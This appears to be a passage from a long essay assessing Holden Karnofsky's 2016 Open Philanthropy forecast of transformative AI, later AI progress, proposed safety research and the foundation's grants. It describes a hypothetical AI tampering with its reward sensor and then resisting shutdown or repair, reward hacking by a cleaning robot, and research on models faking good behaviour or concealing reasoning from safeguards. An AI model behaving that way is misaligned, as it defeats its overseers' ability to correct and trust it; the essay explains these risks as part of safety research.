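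The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and became slightly more positive about their plans. But a few prominent researchers they thought likely to be sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the risks of advanced AI. They also had a reason to be polite, because the foundation planned to fund work in their field. The conversations show that well-informed outsiders did not find the foundation's views absurd, but this is far from independent support for a probability of 10%.

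Replies to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) gave more detail about this circle's private views. One person recalled a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, in which eight people each drew a probability curve for the arrival of AGI without seeing the others'. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with five of the eight between 2032 and 2035. In a separate comment, someone recalled that many people at the time, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, had timelines of 10 to 20 years.

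Another participant in the debate that followed Yudkowsky's post described a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom the foundation seemed to treat as senior advisers on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept quiet because they feared that others would conclude AI was important to get involved in without also concluding it was dangerous. These are recollections, and the account of the talk does not name the speakers. If they are accurate, "at least 10%" may have understated what some of the advisers believed, and the secrecy had a purpose beyond protecting unfinished work.

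The advisers' optimism about the speed of progress has held up better than some more formal forecasts. Steinhardt later commissioned outside forecasts of AI progress, which one participant in the debate says were huge underestimates.

Dario Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and Amodei is its chief executive. Karnofsky joined in January 2025 to work on safety planning. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Dario's sister and Anthropic's president and co-founder. Karnofsky has disclosed that she owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI and has pledged to give away 80% of the Anthropic shares, though the pledge is not legally binding. These interests arose after the 2016 post and cannot have influenced it. But they give Karnofsky and Dario Amodei a financial stake in how people now judge AI's prospects, so their later statements about timelines do not replace independent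 evidence.

### General methods since 2016

Difficulties with unsupervised learning did not cause the slowdown that Karnofsky thought possible. In the 2015 conversations, Olah had passed on a complaint from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that companies were neglecting unsupervised learning even though unlabelled data was far more plentiful than labelled data. Language models overcame much of the difficulty by learning to predict the next word in a passage. The network compares each guess with the actual word, so nobody has to label the data. OpenAI trained its first GPT model this way in 2018, and this kind of training became the first step in building the leading chatbots.

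This solution amounts to turning an unsupervised problem into a supervised one. Open Philanthropy's notes describe many researchers doing the same with other problems in 2015. The notes even list next-word prediction among the successes of neural networks, but do not suggest that it might lead to general abilities.

The same pattern has continued. In late 2025, many people in the industry thought AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) would need a major new ability, such as learning continually on the job. But within about two months agents had become far more useful, without visible progress on the supposed obstacles. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) found no better explanation than more data, more computing power and reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever worked.

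Whether this took one to three breakthroughs depends on what counts as a breakthrough. The transformer (the network design behind language models, published in 2017), training on unlabelled text, and reinforcement learning for reasoning could count as three, or as none if all are seen as extensions of deep learning. Karnofsky's wording allows either count, so the number is hard to refute.

The broader disagreement between the two views has a clearer result. A single trained model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, well beyond the Atari result that would have seemed so impressive in 2016. Logical reasoning, which Karnofsky had listed as a weakness of deep learning, has become one of its strengths. The algorithms proved to be general, but much of the training still targets particular skills. Wiblin points out that AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the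 answer automatically, and that companies make large gains on whatever skill they concentrate on, mostly coding so far.

### The detailed definition in December 2026

Karnofsky's detailed definition gave three ways for AI to count as transformative, and AI has come closest to the one about AI scientists. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. In October, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that a Claude model had found the core of a major result in computer science with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. So AI can now do some important research unaided. But the definition requires systems that can perform every function of human scientists in developing a new technology, and proofs are limited evidence of that because they need no laboratory and a computer can often check them.

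Research on AI itself is a closer test, and the evidence there is still of machines helping people. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders again have to take a crucial part of the case on trust.

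On the public evidence, AI can't yet do all of a scientist's work. It is too early to judge the rest of the test, which is whether people credit the resulting technology with a historic transition.

The description of AI workers can already be checked. AI almost certainly cannot yet do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016. More than a quarter of the world's workers were in farming that year, and many others worked in construction, cleaning, driving or care. AI is closer to passing the test on wages, because office work is better paid, but it must do the work "unaided", which is demanding.

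By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. Those tasks are unusually well specified, however. METR's rule of thumb is that, among tasks of a length at which a model succeeds half the time, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. An employer can let the model retry the middle third, but still needs people for the tasks it never completes. The advisers had made a related point in 2015, that going from 90% automation to 100% brings disproportionately large returns. In trials, AI managers still struggled to run a real shop and café.

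Employment figures are only indirect evidence, because they measure how much employers use AI, while the definition concerns what AI could do. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, reported that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Slow adoption could partly explain why the fall is so small in one of the occupations most exposed to AI, but if AI could already do half of the world's paid work at a competitive price, there would probably be much larger losses somewhere.

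The third description covers AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives a transition. It would also cover AI that improved AI until it transformed the economy, since the description of AI scientists requires them to develop some other technology. Only hindsight can show whether such a transition has begun, but growth figures show no sign of one so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of that comes from investment in AI rather than from its use, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". However, the start of the industrial revolution might not have been visible in growth figures either, because the acceleration took something like 150 years.

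## The research areas in the companion post and the funding that followed

In the companion post, Karnofsky explained what he thought could go wrong with transformative AI, why too few people were working on these risks, and what researchers could usefully do long before the technology existed.

### From a forecast to a case for funding

Karnofsky worried that transformative AI might cause a global catastrophe, through either misuse or an accident. He did not think the systems of 2016 posed these risks, and he expected AI to do more good than harm overall.

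Misuse could be catastrophic because AI might speed up the development of another very powerful technology. If an authoritarian government or a terrorist group controlled it, Karnofsky thought the potential damage was "nearly limitless" and possibly permanent. Open Philanthropy's 2015 report on the cause had already included a military version of this risk, suggested by Dario Amodei. If one country expected another to automate its military strategy, that expectation alone could upset nuclear deterrence.

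Accidents were harder to explain. As a system gets better at pursuing the goal its programmers wrote down, it finds methods they did not foresee. Some of these may be harmful, either because the written goal differs from the intended one or because the system does not detect that its circumstances have changed. Programmers could easily miss the problem, since a harmful strategy can look like a clever one and may appear only in complicated situations that no test reproduced. Institutions racing to deploy their systems might not take enough care to find it.

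Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. He still considered the stakes high enough to outweigh the 10% discount on timing. He gave no probability for a catastrophe, so readers could not do the calculation themselves. He gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

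Karnofsky also argued that work on AI risks was neglected. In 2015, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, and Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers. By May 2016 Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He also saw little overlap between the specialist organisations and mainstream AI research, where researchers had few incentives to study the risks. He acknowledged that companies and academics might end up covering everything, making the foundation's work unnecessary.

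Karnofsky had worried that work done so early would be futile. The 20-year forecast eased that worry, as did conversations about technical problems that seemed worth solving whenever transformative AI arrived. He also thought that even if the early research proved useless, it would train people who could do better work later. This is reasonable, and many philanthropists have built fields this way, but it makes the plan hard to test. In the 2017 talk *Potential risks from advanced AI*, Dewey explained that it is very hard to get feedback on whether such work helps, so the foundation intended to track the growth of the field instead. That growth can be measured, but it doesn't show whether the work has made anyone safer.

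### The technical research areas

Karnofsky listed the following areas without ranking them.

- Value learning means designing systems that work out what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, one approach to this, a system observes behaviour and infers the goal that would explain it. Human error complicates the inference, since someone who loses at chess was probably not trying to lose.
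- Better-behaved agents would not seize control of their own rewards, would avoid unreasonably far-reaching side effects, and would cope with goals that their designers had specified badly.
- Reliability covers transparency, so that people can understand how a system reaches its outputs, and robustness when its inputs differ greatly from its training data. A system that can't handle unfamiliar inputs should at least detect them.
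- Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. It is hard to apply to neural networks, partly because nobody can write an exact specification for something like "recognises pedestrians".
- Theoretical work would clarify which properties a powerful AI system ought to have in the first place.
- Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, had described his own approach in a series of blog posts. Roughly, he wanted to train AI systems to take actions that a human overseer would approve of, and to give the overseer help from other AI systems so that supervision could keep up as the systems became more capable.

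Karnofsky explained one of these problems in more detail. A reinforcement learning system learns to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in an Atari game. A much more capable system, with access to the world outside the game, might find that it could alter its reward sensor to always report the maximum. Doing so would formally solve the problem it was set.

Testing might not reveal the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 point per step, honest play earns 0.6, and tampering with the sensor takes 1,000 steps during which the system earns nothing. In a test of 2,000 steps, honest play earns 1,200 points and tampering earns 1,000, so the system plays honestly. Over 100,000 steps, honest play earns 60,000 and tampering earns 99,000. Once the sensor is compromised, each further step adds a point, so the system has a reason to prevent anyone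 from switching it off or repairing the sensor.

Karnofsky described a remedy in which the system pursues a real goal in its environment that it can observe only indirectly, instead of the signal that stands in for the goal. This is difficult because any evidence the system uses to judge its success is another signal it might corrupt. The example also assumes that the system plans ahead to maximise reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past, and the resulting system may not pursue reward itself.

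On 24 June 2016, Karnofsky added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper by his three technical advisers, Christiano and two others. Amodei and his co-authors illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

1. **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
2. **Reward hacking.** If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may simply stop looking.
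3. **Scalable oversight.** Its owner can't inspect every room, so it must learn good behaviour from occasional feedback.
4. **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

Karnofsky's list already included side effects, reward hacking and distributional shift. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made them easier for mainstream researchers to take up by describing them as faults that could be studied in ordinary machine learning systems, without assuming anything about superintelligence. The paper was not an independent endorsement of his list, because the same small group that had advised the foundation on timelines was also helping to decide which safety problems counted as important.

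### Policy research and the fear of early regulation

Karnofsky also wanted institutions with policy expertise to study how transformative AI might arrive and how governments, companies and individual researchers should respond in each scenario. These institutions would work with AI researchers to identify signs that a particular scenario was becoming more likely. They could start with nearer-term questions, such as how to limit the misuse of surveillance and drones.

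He thought this work could easily backfire. He believed that regulating AI in 2016 would probably have been unhelpful or worse, because it could slow beneficial systems or drive research underground or abroad. People paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which could lead to such regulation. Researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. But exaggerated media coverage had already made premature regulation a real possibility, so he was willing to fund credible analysis of whether and when governments should act, even if the answer was "not for the foreseeable future".

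This caution is hard to reconcile with his argument about urgency, since regulatory agencies take as long to build as other institutions. Open Philanthropy partly addressed this by funding analysts before there was anything to regulate, so they could be ready when governments needed them.

Open Philanthropy planned four main kinds of grants: quick grants to existing organisations, support for technical research, independent policy analysis, and fellowships or similar programmes to train people in both AI and its risks. A fifth category covered anything else that came up. Karnofsky warned that the foundation might not recommend large sums for a long time.

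### What the foundation paid for

Four early grants show how closely it followed the plan.

| Recipient | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | about $5.6 million over five years |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million over three years |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | 2019 | $55 million over five years |

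The Berkeley grant matched the plan closely. It helped launch an academic centre under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and value learning was one of the centre's main subjects.

The MIRI grant was a quick grant to an existing organisation that did theoretical work. The foundation had strong reservations about the research and chose the sum partly to send a message. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that the foundation could have given anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure for signalling reasons. In 2017 the foundation increased its support to $3.75 million over three years.

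The grant to OpenAI departed most clearly from the plan. The companion post mentioned OpenAI as another organisation trying to reduce the risks, and nothing in the plan suggested paying for influence over a developer of advanced AI. But part of the grant's purpose was to gain a seat on OpenAI's board, which Karnofsky took. The grant was $10 million a year, five times the combined 2015 budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Amodei and Christiano were by then working at OpenAI while also advising the foundation, which disclosed the connection.

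The grant remains controversial, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* covers whether Karnofsky regretted it. One defender argued that the grant had proved worthwhile when OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) over four years. A critic replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI's total grew 4.2-fold a year, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of the total by 2027. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this work in 2024. Nobody has shown that the promise depended on a board seat from years earlier.

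The CSET grant was the largest of the four. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the centre launched with the money in 2019. It focused on national security and provided the policy expertise that Karnofsky had found missing. By giving it so much, the foundation also showed that it did not treat AI risk as purely a problem for computer scientists, which became relevant in the later dispute.

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 technical research areas and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Transparency and robustness had become much larger subjects since 2016. Reward hacking was still included, but mainly as the problem of models exploiting mistakes by human supervisors. Much of the rest would have been hard to propose in 2016, such as studying language models that fake good behaviour during training or conceal their reasoning, and testing safeguards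 on the assumption that a model is actively trying to defeat them. Inverse reinforcement learning and formal verification no longer had areas of their own.

The change makes Karnofsky's earlier worry that research could become obsolete look partly justified. Some of the proposed methods became outdated, but the problems he described in general terms remained relevant. The foundation also kept its emphasis on people. Most of its later AI funding went to developing talent and to basic research, and much less went to campaigns for particular policies.

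### The dispute over timelines and money

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky said that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had believed that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and that the chance of AI ruining humanity was 10% or less. He considered both beliefs badly wrong and said they had determined how the foundation spent its money. As evidence, he mainly cited Cotra's biological anchors report and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%.

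Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding, or that the foundation had used its reputation to promote their views. He would not count evidence that it had tolerated internal dissent or publicly conceded a 10% chance by 2036. He compared the foundation to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within a week while someone else is trying to get the passengers into lifeboats. The comparison assumes that the ship is already sinking, which is the point in dispute.

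Some replies challenged his description of what people believed. Toby Ord, who ran the 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, noted that the middle of the eight median dates was 2034, then only 17 years away. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said his own timelines had been wrong but did not represent Oxford's. These replies are good evidence against the claim about Oxford, but Ord's colleagues did not control Open Philanthropy's budget. A researcher who had worked at the Berkeley centre thought Yudkowsky's summary of the foundation's views in about 2020 was reasonable, though it left out a lot of variation among the staff.

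The more important disagreement was about what the money was for. A reply in the thread, apparently by Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research, cited the 2016 post as evidence that the foundation had deliberately planned for short timelines. Karnofsky had written in the post that his belief in a probability of at least 10% was an important reason he gave AI priority. The reply added that many staff thought they could have more influence if AI came soon and was dangerous, so most of the safety funding was aimed at those cases. It said the grants would have been very different if the foundation had done whatever was best on the assumption that AI was over 30 years away and the risk was below 10%.

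The 2016 post is strong evidence that short timelines affected the foundation's priorities. It is weaker evidence about particular grants, since Karnofsky wrote it before making most of them and the grants fit different timelines. Five-year grants to new university centres suit a funder who expects to have 15 or 20 years, while a seat on the board of a leading AI company would be useful much sooner.

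Both sides could be right about the foundation's beliefs. A funder can think AGI is probably more than 30 years away and still fund projects that prepare for the 10% chance that it comes within 20. Raising that chance to 50% would not change which project is best if AI comes soon, but it would make every such project five times as valuable in expectation, which strengthens the case for spending more and sooner. Shlegeris's argument is therefore a better defence of what the foundation funded than of how much it spent.

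Yudkowsky rejected this defence. He thought the value of funding safety "just in case" depended on what would have happened without it, and that ChatGPT, rather than the foundation, had made people take the danger seriously. He also argued that researchers learn what their funders want to hear, and that the resulting papers do more harm than good. The former Berkeley researcher, however, remembered a member of the foundation's staff refusing to reveal an opinion so that grantees would not adapt to it. Neither account is enough to establish how researchers in general behaved. Most of the people arguing also had some stake in the answer. Yudkowsky's institute had received less money than it could have, while Redwood Research and the Berkeley centre were both grantees.

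Commenters also questioned Yudkowsky's own forecasts. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. One commenter took this and a later remark to imply a median date of 2028 to 2030, and argued that Cotra's forecast would prove better if AI capable of killing everyone arrived after 2037. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than publishing a precise estimate built on false premises. Another commenter, titotal, objected that nobody can yet call either side's timelines bad, because AGI has not arrived.

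### Karnofsky's later estimates

Karnofsky replied that making good predictions is different from making good decisions. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was ample reason to act urgently. While he oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk, from 2016 to 2022, he spent considerable time asking what it should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have produced worse results, because many of them wanted less policy work and faster spending on alignment research. He may be right, but he is judging an alternative that he rejected.

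Karnofsky was more willing to concede that his predictions had been poor. In *AI Timelines* (2021), he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The 2036 figure had hardly changed since 2016, although five of the 20 years had passed. He also saw more danger than the companion post suggested. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover were below 10% or above 90%. In the 2025 thread, he said he would now lower the top of that range, perhaps to about 50%.

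His timelines changed much more. In November 2021, he wrote that he could sympathise with someone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 40–50%, but would struggle to understand anyone who put it above 50%. By December 2025, he himself put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%.
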